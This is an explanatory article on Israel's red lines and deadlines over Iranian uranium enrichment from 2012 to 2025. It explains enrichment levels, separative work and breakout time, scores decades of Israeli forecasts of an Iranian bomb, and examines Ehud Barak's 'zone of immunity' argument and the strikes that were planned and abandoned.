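# Israeli deadlines and red lines on Iranian uranium enrichment, 2012 to 2025

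## What did Israel threaten to stop, and how does enrichment lead to a bomb?

Iran enriches uranium and describes the work as civilian. Israeli governments have long regarded it as a way to build a nuclear bomb for use against Israel. By late 2011, Israeli leaders were publicly stating how far they would let the work go, and sometimes setting deadlines. Iran blamed Israel for sabotage and killings, but Israel did not openly carry out its threats until 13 June 2025, when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A larger war, which Israel and the United States fought together, followed in February 2026.

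Israel threatened to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, but its leaders drew most of their red lines at enrichment, an earlier step. Enrichment takes large plants and years of work, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks declared nuclear material, can weigh the enriched uranium. Bomb design doesn't need large buildings or much material, so outsiders can easily miss it. Both sides in the dispute have used the IAEA's figures to argue their case.

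### Uranium, gas and centrifuges

Natural uranium is a mixture of two kinds of atom. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which splits easily and releases energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and useless as the explosive in a simple bomb. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235.

The two kinds of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them by weight. This works best in a gas. As the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains, a separate conversion plant first turns uranium oxide from the mine into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine that is a gas at fairly low temperatures. Operators then feed the gas into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at high speed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* describes how the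 heavier molecules move to the wall and the lighter ones collect near the center. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so plants connect them in long chains, or cascades. The stream slightly richer in uranium-235 goes on to the next machine, and the poorer stream goes back to the one before. The leftover uranium, poor in uranium-235, is called tails.

Four levels recur in the dispute with Iran:

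- 3.67 percent is the cap in the 2015 nuclear deal, and lies within the 3 to 5 percent that ordinary power reactors use.
- 20 percent fuels some research reactors. It is also where the IAEA puts the border between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.
- 60 percent is the level Iran has produced since April 2021. No other state without nuclear weapons makes highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).
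- 90 percent, roughly, is weapons grade.

### Why 20 percent is most of the way

Uranium enriched to 20 percent is close to nine tenths of the way to a bomb, not the one fifth you would get by reading the percentages as a scale from 0 to 100.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing other uranium atoms, most of them in the early stages. *Bibi's Bomb* (2012), a guest post on Arms Control Wonk, repeats a simple illustration from the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves seven in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves seven in 35, or 20 percent. Removing only 27 more leaves seven in eight, which is close to weapons grade, and the first 23 of those 27 already bring the share to nearly 60 percent.

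Counting atoms ignores the tails, and it treats every removal as equally hard. Engineers use separative work instead, the standard measure of the effort that centrifuges spend. It is not a measure of energy. Its unit is the kilogram of separative work, also called a separative work unit or SWU, and course notes from MIT treat the cost of an enrichment job as directly proportional to it. The formula is:

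SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the "value function", which is zero when half the uranium is uranium-235 and rises as that fraction moves toward 0 or 1. The total mass of uranium is conserved, so F = P + W. The mass of uranium-235 is also conserved, so F·f = P·p + W·w. Combining these equations gives F = P·(p − w)/(f − w).

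Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, requires (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kilograms of feed, and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values are V(p) = 1.76 for the product, V(w) = 5.77 for the tails and V(f) = 4.87 for the feed. Using unrounded values, the work required is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

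The same calculation for one kilogram of uranium at 20 percent gives 38 SWU, about a fifth of the figure for 90 percent. But that kilogram contains only 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235, the material a bomb-maker wants, compared with 0.9 kilograms at 90 percent. Per kilogram of uranium-235, the work is about 192 SWU at 20 percent and 214 at 90 percent. The table below applies these figures to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, an amount explained later.

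| Enrichment level | Uranium that holds 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work from natural uranium | Share of the work for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 714 kg | 3,100 SWU | 58% |
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,170 SWU | 59% |
| 5% | 500 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

The shares depend slightly on the tails. With tails of 0.2 percent instead of 0.3, the share for 3.5 percent uranium becomes 61 percent and the share for 20 percent uranium becomes 91 percent. These changes don't affect the argument, and both sets of figures fit the "70 percent" and "90 percent" marks on the drawing of a bomb that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up at the United Nations in 2012.

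So a government that waits for 90 percent before it acts has waited until nearly all the enrichment work is done. This is a good reason, and the best one, for drawing lines at levels that sound low. But the share of work done measures only how little remains, and isn't evidence that anyone intends to finish it. Iran told the IAEA that it enriched to 5 percent for reactor fuel and to 20 percent for research reactors, and uranium at those levels does have those uses. A line at 20 percent therefore applies equally to a state that wants a bomb and one that wants research fuel.

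### From enough uranium to a bomb

The usual measure of how much uranium is enough for a bomb is the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, it is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235, because that material needs more processing first. The 42 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium that journalists often equate with one bomb is based on the 25-kilogram figure, since 42 times 0.6 is 25.2.

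The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan how often inspectors visit, though people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. The figure allows for material lost in manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, compared with the IAEA's 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for that. A guest post on Arms Control Wonk also calls one significant quantity too high a bar for a realistic first weapon. The 25-kilogram figure is a convention that is useful as long as everyone uses it, but a count of "bombs' worth" based on it could be too low.

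Breakout time is the time needed to enrich enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It is roughly the separative work remaining divided by the centrifuges' annual capacity. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, a round number for illustration and not an estimate for Iran, would need about 13 months to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium. With enough starting material, it would need about five months from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, five or six weeks from 20 percent, and nine or ten days from 60 percent. A state could shorten these times by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste (the tails), which saves separative work but uses more feed. Rearranging the cascades would add time.

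Breakout time can therefore shrink without a rise in enrichment level if Iran adds centrifuges or builds up a larger stock of enriched uranium. In December 2024, for example, Iran began feeding two cascades at one plant with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. The product stayed at 60 percent, but the IAEA found that the plant's monthly output rose to more than 34 kilograms. A red line defined only by enrichment level would not have covered this change.

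Breakout time also excludes weaponization, which means turning the enriched uranium gas into metal, shaping the metal, and building the explosives and electronics that set it off. The IAEA estimates that making finished metal components takes one to three weeks from pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, or seven to ten days if the material is already metal. These estimates assume that the workshops exist, that the builders have tested the process, and that the non-nuclear parts are ready. They also leave out final assembly. Weaponization takes longer for a state that has not made these preparations, and how much longer is one of the main points on which Israeli and American estimates have differed. Speakers on all sides have treated "weeks from enough uranium" and "weeks from a bomb" as if they meant the same thing.

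### Kilograms of what?

Even careful people have misread reports on Iran's stockpile because the IAEA has used two different measures of weight. In 2012 it gave its main figures in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas. In recent years it has given stocks in kilograms of uranium, but it still reports the plants' output in kilograms of the gas. Fluorine makes up about a third of the gas's weight. A uranium atom weighs about 238 atomic mass units and six fluorine atoms add 114, so one kilogram of gas contains 238/352, or 0.676, kilograms of uranium.

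By August 2012 Iran had produced 189.4 kilograms of gas enriched up to 20 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012). That is about 128 kilograms of uranium, with roughly 26 kilograms of uranium-235 in it. The Arms Control Association's *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (2012) gave the same quantity as 189 kilograms of "enriched uranium". Taken literally, that would mean 38 kilograms of uranium-235, half as much again. (Either way the figure is for everything produced up to then. Iran had already turned some of the gas into oxide for fuel.)

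The same confusion affects descriptions of the 2015 deal. One summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the limit on Iran's stock both as 300 kilograms of uranium and as 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, a gas. The hexafluoride figure is correct. The Media Line's *Iran’s Enriched Uranium Stockpile Surpasses Accord Limits, UN Watchdog Reports* puts the cap at 202.8 kilograms, which is the same limit counted as uranium. Comparing a figure from 2012 with one from 2025 therefore requires converting them to the same measure first.

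### The sites and the 2015 deal

Three sites matter most. At Isfahan, Iran converts uranium ore concentrate into the gas that feeds the centrifuges, and also makes reactor fuel. According to the IAEA, equipment Iran installed there to produce uranium metal was ready but unused in May 2025. Natanz is the main enrichment site, with a large plant that began work in 2007 and a smaller, older pilot plant. Fordow, near Qom, began enriching in 2011. It is smaller than Natanz but underground, and Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* describes it as fortified against most airstrikes. Moving work from Natanz to Fordow puts it out of reach of many bombs, which mattered a good deal to Israel because it has fewer heavy weapons than the United States.

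In July 2015 Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, here called the 2015 nuclear deal. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted the 3.67 percent cap and the 300-kilogram limit for 15 years and stopped enriching at Fordow. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and in February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether.

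### Red lines and deadlines

A red line is a publicly stated point that an adversary must not pass, with a threat of force attached or implied. A deadline is a date after which, the speaker says, action will follow or will come too late. Politicians often mix the two, as Netanyahu did in his 2012 speech when he drew a red line before the end of the 20 percent stage and added that Iran would get there "by next spring, at most by next summer at current enrichment rates".

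The difference between a red line and a deadline matters for judging whether a threat failed. Iran decides whether and when to cross a red line. It could stay just short of it for ten years, and Israel would never have to act or back down. One could even call that a success. A deadline arrives whatever Iran does, and a leader who lets it pass without acting has to explain why.

The date may have been only a forecast, since it assumed "current enrichment rates," which can change. According to the Arms Control Wonk post, Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent shrank slightly between May and August 2012 because Iran was converting it to oxide. If a forecast date slips for that kind of reason, the delay doesn't show that the threat was empty. It is much harder to excuse a leader who threatens to respond to a specific act and then does nothing when it happens.

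Lines also differ in what they measure. A leader can draw one at a level, an amount, a place or an activity, and Israeli leaders have used all four:

| Date | Speaker | Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Ehud Barak, defense minister | Iran's entry into a "zone of immunity", where a strike could no longer stop the program | Deadline, less than a year away |
| September 2012 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister | Enough 20 percent uranium to make one bomb's worth after further enrichment | Red line, with a deadline of spring or summer 2013 |
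| September 2021 | Naftali Bennett, prime minister | An Iranian nuclear weapon, with all earlier red lines by his account already crossed | Red line |
| May 2023 | Yoav Gallant, defense minister | Enrichment to 90 percent | Red line |
| June 2025 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister | Steps to turn enriched uranium into a weapon | Reason given on the day of the attack |

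## How accurate were Israeli predictions of an Iranian bomb?

Israeli politicians and intelligence officers began giving dates for an Iranian bomb about twenty years before Netanyahu drew his red line at the United Nations. Iran had no bomb on any of the dates they gave for a finished weapon. Their predictions of when Iran would be able to enrich uranium, or would have enough of it for one bomb, were more accurate, but critics often count those as failed bomb predictions too.

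When the war of February 2026 began, lists of the old warnings spread again, along with clips of Netanyahu whose captions dated them as far back as 1992, according to International Business Times UK's *'The Deadline Is Getting Extremely Close'* (2026). The 1992 date is probably a mistake. Informed Comment (2012), citing a timeline in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Netanyahu predicted in 1992 that Iran was "3 to 5 years" from a nuclear weapon. Opinio Juris' *Yet Another Estimate of When Iran Will Have the Bomb* (2013) lists that warning under 1992 and a second "three to five years" warning from Netanyahu under 1995. But the Monitor has since moved the warning to 1995, in an editor's note to *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*. The Dish's *Dick Morris Award Nominee* (2013) also dates the same words to 1995, in a January speech in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

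The lists also blur what he predicted. Uskowi on Iran's *Netanyahu* (2010) gives the fuller wording: within three to five years Iran would become "autonomous in its ability to develop and produce a nuclear bomb", with no need for imports. Netanyahu's *Fighting Terrorism* (1995) spells out the sequence. Iran would need three to five years to gain the prerequisites, and then "five to seven years at most" before it could assemble weapons. That puts the weapon between 2003 and 2007, not in 2000. (This doesn't rescue the forecast, since Iran had no weapon in 2007 either.)

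Barak's "zone of immunity" was also misreported. He said in November 2011 that in "three quarters" nobody would be able to do anything practical about the program, but The Forward's headline, *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, presented this as a prediction of when Iran would have a bomb.

| What the speaker predicted | Speaker and date | Claim | Implied date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weapon | Shimon Peres, foreign minister, 1992 | A nuclear warhead by 1999 | 1999 | No weapon |
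| Finished weapon | Netanyahu, member of parliament, February 1993 | A first bomb by 1999 | 1999 | No weapon |
| Finished weapon | Unnamed senior official, 1995 | A device in "more or less five years" if no foreign power interrupts the program | About 2000 | No weapon; some foreign interference |
| Finished weapon | Netanyahu, 1995 book | Able to assemble weapons 8 to 12 years on | 2003–2007 | No weapon |
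| Finished weapon | Aharon Ze'evi Farkash, military intelligence chief, January 2005 | A first weapon, if Iran does not stop enriching | 2007–2009 | Iran enriched; no weapon |
| Finished weapon | Revised Israeli assessment, August 2005 | A bomb by 2012, the capability in 2008 | 2012 | No weapon |
| Finished weapon | Meir Dagan, Mossad chief, June 2009 | Could launch a nuclear weapon by 2014 | 2014 | No weapon |
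| Ability or material | Netanyahu, January 1995 | "Autonomous" in its ability to make a bomb | 1998–2000 | Missed; the main enrichment plant started in 2007 |
| Ability or material | Yossi Baidatz, military intelligence, June 2009 | Enough fissile material for a first bomb by year's end | End of 2009 | Right for low-enriched uranium, wrong for weapons-grade |
| Ability or material | Netanyahu, November 2009 | Can make one bomb now, or several in a year or two | 2009–2011 | Untested; Iran made none |
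| Ability or material | Mossad official, November 2009 | Technically able to build a weapon | 2010–2011 | Untested; Iran made none |
| Point of no return | Netanyahu, July 1996 | The deadline for prevention is "getting extremely close" | None | Impossible to score |
| Point of no return | Farkash, January 2005 | Six months from enriching uranium for a bomb | Mid-2005 | Missed |
| Point of no return | Shaul Mofaz, defense minister, early 2005 | "Less than one year away" from full enrichment capability | Early 2006 | About a year early |
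| Point of no return | Military intelligence's head of research, early 2005 | Full enrichment capability | Early 2007 | About right |
| Point of no return | Barak, May 2009 | 6 to 18 months left to stop Iran | By late 2010 | No weapon then or by 2025 |
| Finished weapon | Netanyahu, 13 June 2025 | A weapon within a year or a few months "if not stopped" | Mid-2026 | Israel attacked the same day |

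### What the dates referred to

Forecasts of a finished weapon are the easiest to check and the least accurate. Peres made one on French television, according to Informed Comment, and Netanyahu made one in a newspaper column, which Druckman quotes in *Netanyahu in 1993*. Israel's official assessments from 1993 onward also predicted a bomb, by 1998 at the latest, according to a diplomat cited in a report on leaked American cables, reposted by the blog pakistan888 (2013).

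Forecasts about material were more accurate. Whether Baidatz's claim, which appears in a Washington Institute collection of statements, was correct depends on what "fissile material" means. Gal Beckerman wrote in *With Each New Assessment, Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Reset*, a 2009 survey of shifting estimates in The Forward, that Iran had by all accounts made low-enriched uranium, "possibly enough to make a crude bomb". That uranium needed further enrichment, so Baidatz was right if he meant the raw material for a bomb but wrong if he meant weapons-grade uranium. The date in Netanyahu's 2012 speech was also a forecast about material.

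"Capability" is even more ambiguous. The cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) records Netanyahu telling visiting members of Congress on 16 November 2009 that Iran could make one bomb now. The Los Angeles Times' *WikiLeaks and Israel* (2010) reports, from another account of what he told the Americans that month, that Iran was only months away from nuclear capability. A speaker can defend both statements if he doesn't say whether he is counting from the existing uranium stockpile, the decision to enrich it further or the start of work on the weapon.

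In 2005 Israeli officials mostly used "point of no return" to mean mastery of enrichment, according to a US cable from March of that year in Jewish Virtual Library's *Leaked Cables on Israel* (2005). Sailan Muslim reprints the cable's list of estimates. Besides the two in the table, the list includes one from Israel's atomic energy commission, which expected Iran to have the capability within six months of ending the enrichment suspension it had agreed with European governments. A few Israeli officials admitted informally that the Americans should treat all these dates with caution. Still, the dates were fairly accurate, as the large plant at Natanz began work in 2007, just when the head of research had expected full capability.

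The idea that nothing could stop Iran after it passed the point of no return proved wrong. Iran passed that point, accepted a cap on enrichment eight years later, and still had no bomb ten years after that. Meanwhile, by Beckerman's count, Israeli intelligence had announced a new point of no return almost every year. Barak gave another in May 2009, when he warned that stopping Iran "might still be viable" for another 6 to 18 months. NDTV describes such deadlines as a pressure tactic that Israeli officials had been setting and extending for years.

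### Were the forecasts conditional?

Israel's best defence is that its leaders issued the warnings to prevent an Iranian bomb, and that prevention worked. The 1995 warning came with a demand for economic sanctions and an international front led by the United States. In his 1996 speech to Congress, Netanyahu asked for "immediate and effective prevention" and gave no date (Congressional Record, 1996). He was still making this case in June 2026, when he said that three decades of international efforts, with himself at the forefront, had limited Iran's nuclear ambitions, according to Azernews' *Netanyahu*.

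There is evidence that outside pressure slowed Iran's nuclear program. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1997 that American pressure on Iran's suppliers had forced Iran to change its suspected timetable, and that experts then expected a wait of eight to ten years. US intelligence agencies jointly judged in the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003 "primarily in response to international pressure", according to CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. In February 2021 Tamir Heiman, the head of Israeli military intelligence, said Iran was "at least two years" from a weapon and credited American and Israeli pressure, according to Berman (2021), *What Israel Is Telling Biden About Iran*.

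Anyone can add "unless someone stops them" to a forecast after it fails, and a forecast that allows this can't be proved wrong. So it matters who stated the condition beforehand. The unnamed official of 1995 did, saying Iran would have a device in about five years if no foreign power interrupted the program. Farkash did too, and the atomic energy commission tied its date to the end of the suspension. Peres's forecast, as Informed Comment reports it, has no condition. Netanyahu's 1993 column implies one by calling for action to keep the tools of a bomb from Iran, but Druckman's account of the column gives the 1999 date without qualification. Netanyahu's book also attaches no condition to its timetable, which it gives as a maximum ("at most").

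Farkash's forecast is the clearest test because it depended on Iran continuing to enrich uranium, which Iran did. Iran's suspension delayed the work, but the main plant was running by 2007. Iran still had no weapon in 2009 or for many years after.

The 1995 official's prediction is harder to judge. Foreign governments obstructed Iran by pressuring its suppliers. But the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan helped Iran in the late 1980s and mid-1990s, as Beckerman notes, and that should have brought the date of a bomb forward. The 2003 halt came too late to explain why Iran had no bomb in 1999 or 2000.

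At least one big revision came from a new assessment of Iran's program, not from efforts to stop it. In August 2005 Israel moved its date for a bomb from 2007–2009 to 2012. The Forward's *U.S., Israel Backtrack on Iran's Nukes* cites a senior Israeli officer's explanation that Israel had concluded Iran no longer ran a secret military track separate from its civilian one. The earlier dates had assumed that it did.

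### What the intelligence services thought

In private, Israeli officials also explained the missing bomb by saying that Iran hadn't decided to build one. Military intelligence chief Amos Yadlin told an American congressman in May 2009 that Iran could decide to produce a bomb by 2010 but was waiting for the right time, and meant to keep sanctions at a manageable level while it accumulated low-enriched uranium, according to a cable in Jewish Virtual Library's *Leaked Cables on Iran* (2009). That November, a Mossad official told the Americans that by 2010 or 2011 building a weapon would be essentially a political decision, according to another cable in Jewish Virtual Library's *Leaked Cables on Israel* (2009). These accounts fit what happened much better than a countdown does, because a state that is waiting can remain a year away from a bomb for a very long time.

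Israeli officials were not always so careful in private meetings. Late in 2009 Baidatz told a visiting Pentagon official that Iran would need one year to obtain a weapon, and that by 2012 it could build one within weeks. American officials called this a worst-case assessment in a cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, and added that it was "unclear if the Israelis firmly believe this" or wanted to create urgency in Washington.

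Both may be true. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, told Beckerman that people who might be on the receiving end of a bomb look at the worst possible scenario, which is a sensible way to plan a defence. An estimate of the earliest date Iran could have a bomb is also not refuted when that date passes without one. But the speaker has to make clear that it is the earliest possible date, and someone who predicts a bomb "by 1999" has not done so.

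Some Israeli insiders thought the official dates were far too early. Around 2010 Uzi Eilam, a former director of the atomic energy commission, said Iran would probably need seven years, while Yadlin was telling the Knesset that it could probably build a single device that year, Fox News reported. Eilam later raised his estimate to ten years, and the Arms Control Association's *Another View from Israel on Iran's Nuclear Program and What it Means* quotes his reason: "I have learned the hard way that things take time." Iran still had no bomb when the original seven years ran out, so Eilam was right that it wasn't close, but not about the date.

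The sharpest contrast with Netanyahu comes from a secret cable that Mossad sent to South Africa's intelligence service in October 2012, a few weeks after his UN speech. In the cable, which Al Jazeera published in February 2015, Mossad said that Iran was not carrying out the activity needed to produce weapons. This doesn't quite prove that Netanyahu was misleading the UN, as people often claim, because he had talked about uranium and Mossad was talking about weaponization. Mossad also said that Iran's work on enrichment would shorten the time needed to produce weapons once the order was given. Still, someone who heard only the speech would have thought Iran was much closer to a bomb than Mossad believed it was.

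American forecasters also did badly in the 1990s. In early 1992, a House Republican task force claimed a "98 percent certainty" that Iran already had virtually all the parts for two or three weapons, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Starting in the mid-1990s, US intelligence estimated that Iran was 5 to 10 years from being able to produce a weapon, and it repeated that estimate in 2001 and 2005. One observer quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) therefore called it a "rolling estimate".

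The 2007 U.S. intelligence estimate separated Iran's enrichment from its weapons work and reported that the weapons work had stopped. Barak, then Israel's defense minister, agreed about the halt but said that Iran had since been "apparently continuing" the work, according to the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs. Yadlin dated the restart to 2005. The United States and Israel largely agreed on the centrifuges but disagreed about whether the weapons work had resumed.

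The American position had hardly changed by 25 March 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She also called Iran's stock of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

### The forecast of June 2025

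Less than three months later Israel attacked. In a statement that day, printed in Israel Hayom (2025), Netanyahu said that Iran, "if not stopped", might have a weapon in a year or even in a few months. Israel's attack made this conditional forecast impossible to test. A month later, in a Fox News interview that RBC-Ukraine's *Iran poised to deploy nuclear weapons on Israel* (2025) quotes, he left out the condition and recalled Israel warning that Iran "will have a nuclear bomb" within a year and would use it.

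Netanyahu gave two grounds on 13 June 2025. The first was that Iran had produced enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. At 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium each, nine bombs would take 378 kilograms, and the IAEA had just reported a stock of a little over 400 kilograms. The evidence supported this claim, although the uranium still needed a last round of enrichment.

The statement's other claim was that in recent months Iran had taken unprecedented steps "to weaponize" the uranium. The timetable of months depended on this claim, but the statement named no site, experiment or document to support it. Israel's mission in Geneva relied on the IAEA's findings instead. Its text, published by the Embassy of Israel, cites undeclared nuclear material, cleaned-up sites, and the agency's inability to verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. These findings raise serious doubts about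 Iran's honesty with inspectors, but they don't show that Iran had started to build a weapon in the spring of 2025, so outsiders had to take Israeli intelligence's word for it.

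## Why did Israel not attack before Iran entered the zone of immunity?

Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister until early 2013, agreed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. He argued for attacking because, by the time Iran made that decision, Israel would no longer be able to stop the program. He later said that he and Netanyahu tried to get a strike under way in 2010, 2011 and 2012. The army's chief of staff stopped the first attempt, two ministers stopped the second, and the third conflicted with an American military exercise and an American election. Whether the two men would have gone through with a strike is still in dispute.

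### Barak's argument

Barak accepted that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. In CNN's *Israeli Defense Minister* (April 2012), he says Khamenei feared an American response if he broke with the inspectors and started on a weapon, and that this was "the only reason why he did not give the order". Barak therefore expected Khamenei to make the program safe from attack first. Zenko's *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?* quotes Barak's list of the means: more enriched uranium, more centrifuges, more sites and better protection. Once no "surgical" strike (a limited air attack, short of war) could stop the program, Iran would reach what Barak told TIME (2012) was "the natural time" to consider when and how to go for a weapon. On this reasoning, Israel had to act on what Iran was able to do, because a government that waited for the order would always attack too late.

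American intelligence had treated an order from Khamenei to build a bomb as the sign to watch for. Zenko points out that anyone who accepts Barak's logic gives up that red line, and that an attack would then hit a latent capability rather than a weapons program. The theory is also very hard to test, because a leader who is waiting for immunity looks the same from outside as one who doesn't want a bomb.

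If fear of America was holding Khamenei back, Israel losing its ability to strike wouldn't change that, since America could still attack. So Barak also needed to show either that America would soon lose its ability too or that Israel couldn't count on America to use it, and he argued both.

### The Israeli window and the American one

Barak's "three quarters" of a year, counted from November 2011, ran out in August 2012. *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012), by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman in The New York Times, gives the Israeli estimate as of January 2012, which was that Israel had nine months left to attack and America had 15. Those periods would end in October 2012 and April 2013, so the Israeli deadline had moved two months later in two months. In July Barak told TIME that immunity was "not a binary situation", which is more believable than a fixed date but hard to reconcile with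 the deadline he had given earlier.

In an August 2012 interview, a "decision-maker" explained that America had longer to act because it had bigger bombs and bombers and could strike repeatedly. *Barak and Barack* (Rosenthal, 2012) identifies him as Barak. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman, 2018), which draws on interviews with former officials from both countries, reports that Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran "a black eye" while America could "deliver the knockout punch". The two governments also had different thresholds for acting. Israel wanted to stop Iran from becoming able to build a bomb quickly, while Obama wanted to stop any attempt to build one.

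Barak said more than once that America's window for an attack was closing too. PBS (2012) quotes him as saying that soon "neither Israel and probably not even America" could block the program surgically. But the Americans extended their window by improving their bombs. The New York Times' *The Secret History of the Push to Strike Iran* (2019) reports that the Pentagon was improving its Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a bomb for deeply buried targets, and that the Americans used a 30,000-pound bomb to destroy a full-size mock-up of an Iranian plant in the desert. Barak later wrote that by 2012 the Americans had heavy munitions "we couldn't dream of".

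Barak's case was much stronger on the question of trust. He told Obama in 2012 that no president can bind himself to a war a year or two ahead, and that "we can't be sure our friend will show up". Panetta conceded that America was asking for a lot of trust. A country that gives up its own means of stopping a threat depends on its ally's later judgment, and the ally may reasonably see less at stake.

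### What would make the program immune?

Shashank Joshi's *What is the zone of immunity?*, a 2012 analysis for the London defense institute RUSI, separates three developments that people tended to treat as one: the hardening of Fordow, the growing stock of enriched uranium, and the rising number of centrifuges.

Only the hardening makes a plant more difficult to destroy, and it is the obvious reason America would have more time to attack than Israel. But Fordow was already deep. Bergman gives an Israeli intelligence estimate of 220 feet (67 meters), Joshi gives 80 meters, and Katz, in *Barak*, gives close to 100 meters. Joshi found almost no evidence that Iran was strengthening the site any further. The rock over Fordow can't explain why time was running out if it was no thicker in August than in January.

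Between February and August 2012, Iran's total output of uranium enriched to 20 percent doubled. Between May and August, the number of centrifuges installed at Fordow doubled to 2,140, though Iran wasn't yet running the new ones. It isn't obvious how this growth would protect the program from bombing, but Joshi considers two ways. More material and machines might survive a partly successful attack, or a shorter breakout time might let Iran finish breaking out before anyone attacked.

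He doubts both. An attack that left much of Fordow working would be a bad idea whatever the size of the plant, because Iran would be angry and still able to enrich. A dash to weapons-grade uranium would take months, while inspectors could arrive on two hours' notice, and Iran would then need about another year to make a device. Iran had also committed over half its 20 percent uranium to reactor fuel, leaving too little for one bomb.

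Joshi's three developments don't include dispersal, which Barak had stressed from the start. In November 2011 he spoke of "many more sites with many more hidden elements", The Forward reported. Hidden sites would provide the most serious kind of immunity, since even the heaviest bomb is useless against a plant nobody has found. But Barak named no such sites, and all the enrichment inspectors knew about was at Natanz and Fordow.

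### How long a delay counts as success?

Joshi mainly objects to the claim that an attack would soon be unable to "derail" the program. If derailing means ending the program, Iran was already immune, since the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Martin Dempsey, had said that an Israeli attack would delay it but probably not destroy it. If derailing means delaying the program, the claim needs a figure for how long. Without one, Joshi concludes, the zone of immunity is mainly a rhetorical device, used partly to persuade allies to tighten sanctions.

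Iran can be said to enter the zone of immunity when an Israeli attack would no longer delay its nuclear program long enough to justify a war. This definition is coherent, and it doesn't require an attack to end the program. Barak said a strike should delay Iran "by a significant time frame" and probably convince it that the world was determined to block it (Ynet, *Barak*). Bergman reports that Israel believed it could set the program back three to five years.

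The zone of immunity still had no clear starting date, because Israelis disagreed enormously about how long an attack would delay Iran. Rafi Eitan, a veteran Mossad officer, was a cabinet minister in 2006 when someone told him that an attack would delay Iran by three years. He answered, "Not even three months." If Eitan was right, Iran had already been immune for five years when Barak warned about it. American war games also found that an attack would cause only minor setbacks. An attack meant to change Iran's mind could also backfire. Robert Gates, Panetta's predecessor, thought it would rally Iranians behind their government.

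### Three strikes that did not happen

In January 2012 Barak told Bergman that Israel had to meet three sets of conditions before it attacked. It had to be able to cause a major delay to Iran's nuclear program and withstand the counterattack. It needed open or tacit support, particularly from America. It also had to have run out of alternatives and be facing its last chance to attack. These conditions help in interpreting Barak's account of the abandoned strikes, which he recorded for a biography and which Israeli television broadcast against his wishes in August 2015.

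In 2010 the obstacle was military capability. Netanyahu and Barak met the security chiefs at Mossad headquarters that November, and Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, told them that the army had not reached "operational capability". Barak later said that he could in theory have fired Ashkenazi but couldn't have ordered an attack after that answer. Ashkenazi's judgment may not have been purely technical, because he had some latitude in assessing readiness and, according to The Conversation, called air strikes "a strategic mistake" because of the risk of war. Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, and Yuval Diskin, the head of the domestic security service, also opposed an attack. Diskin told Netanyahu and Barak that they had no authority to go to war without the government's approval.

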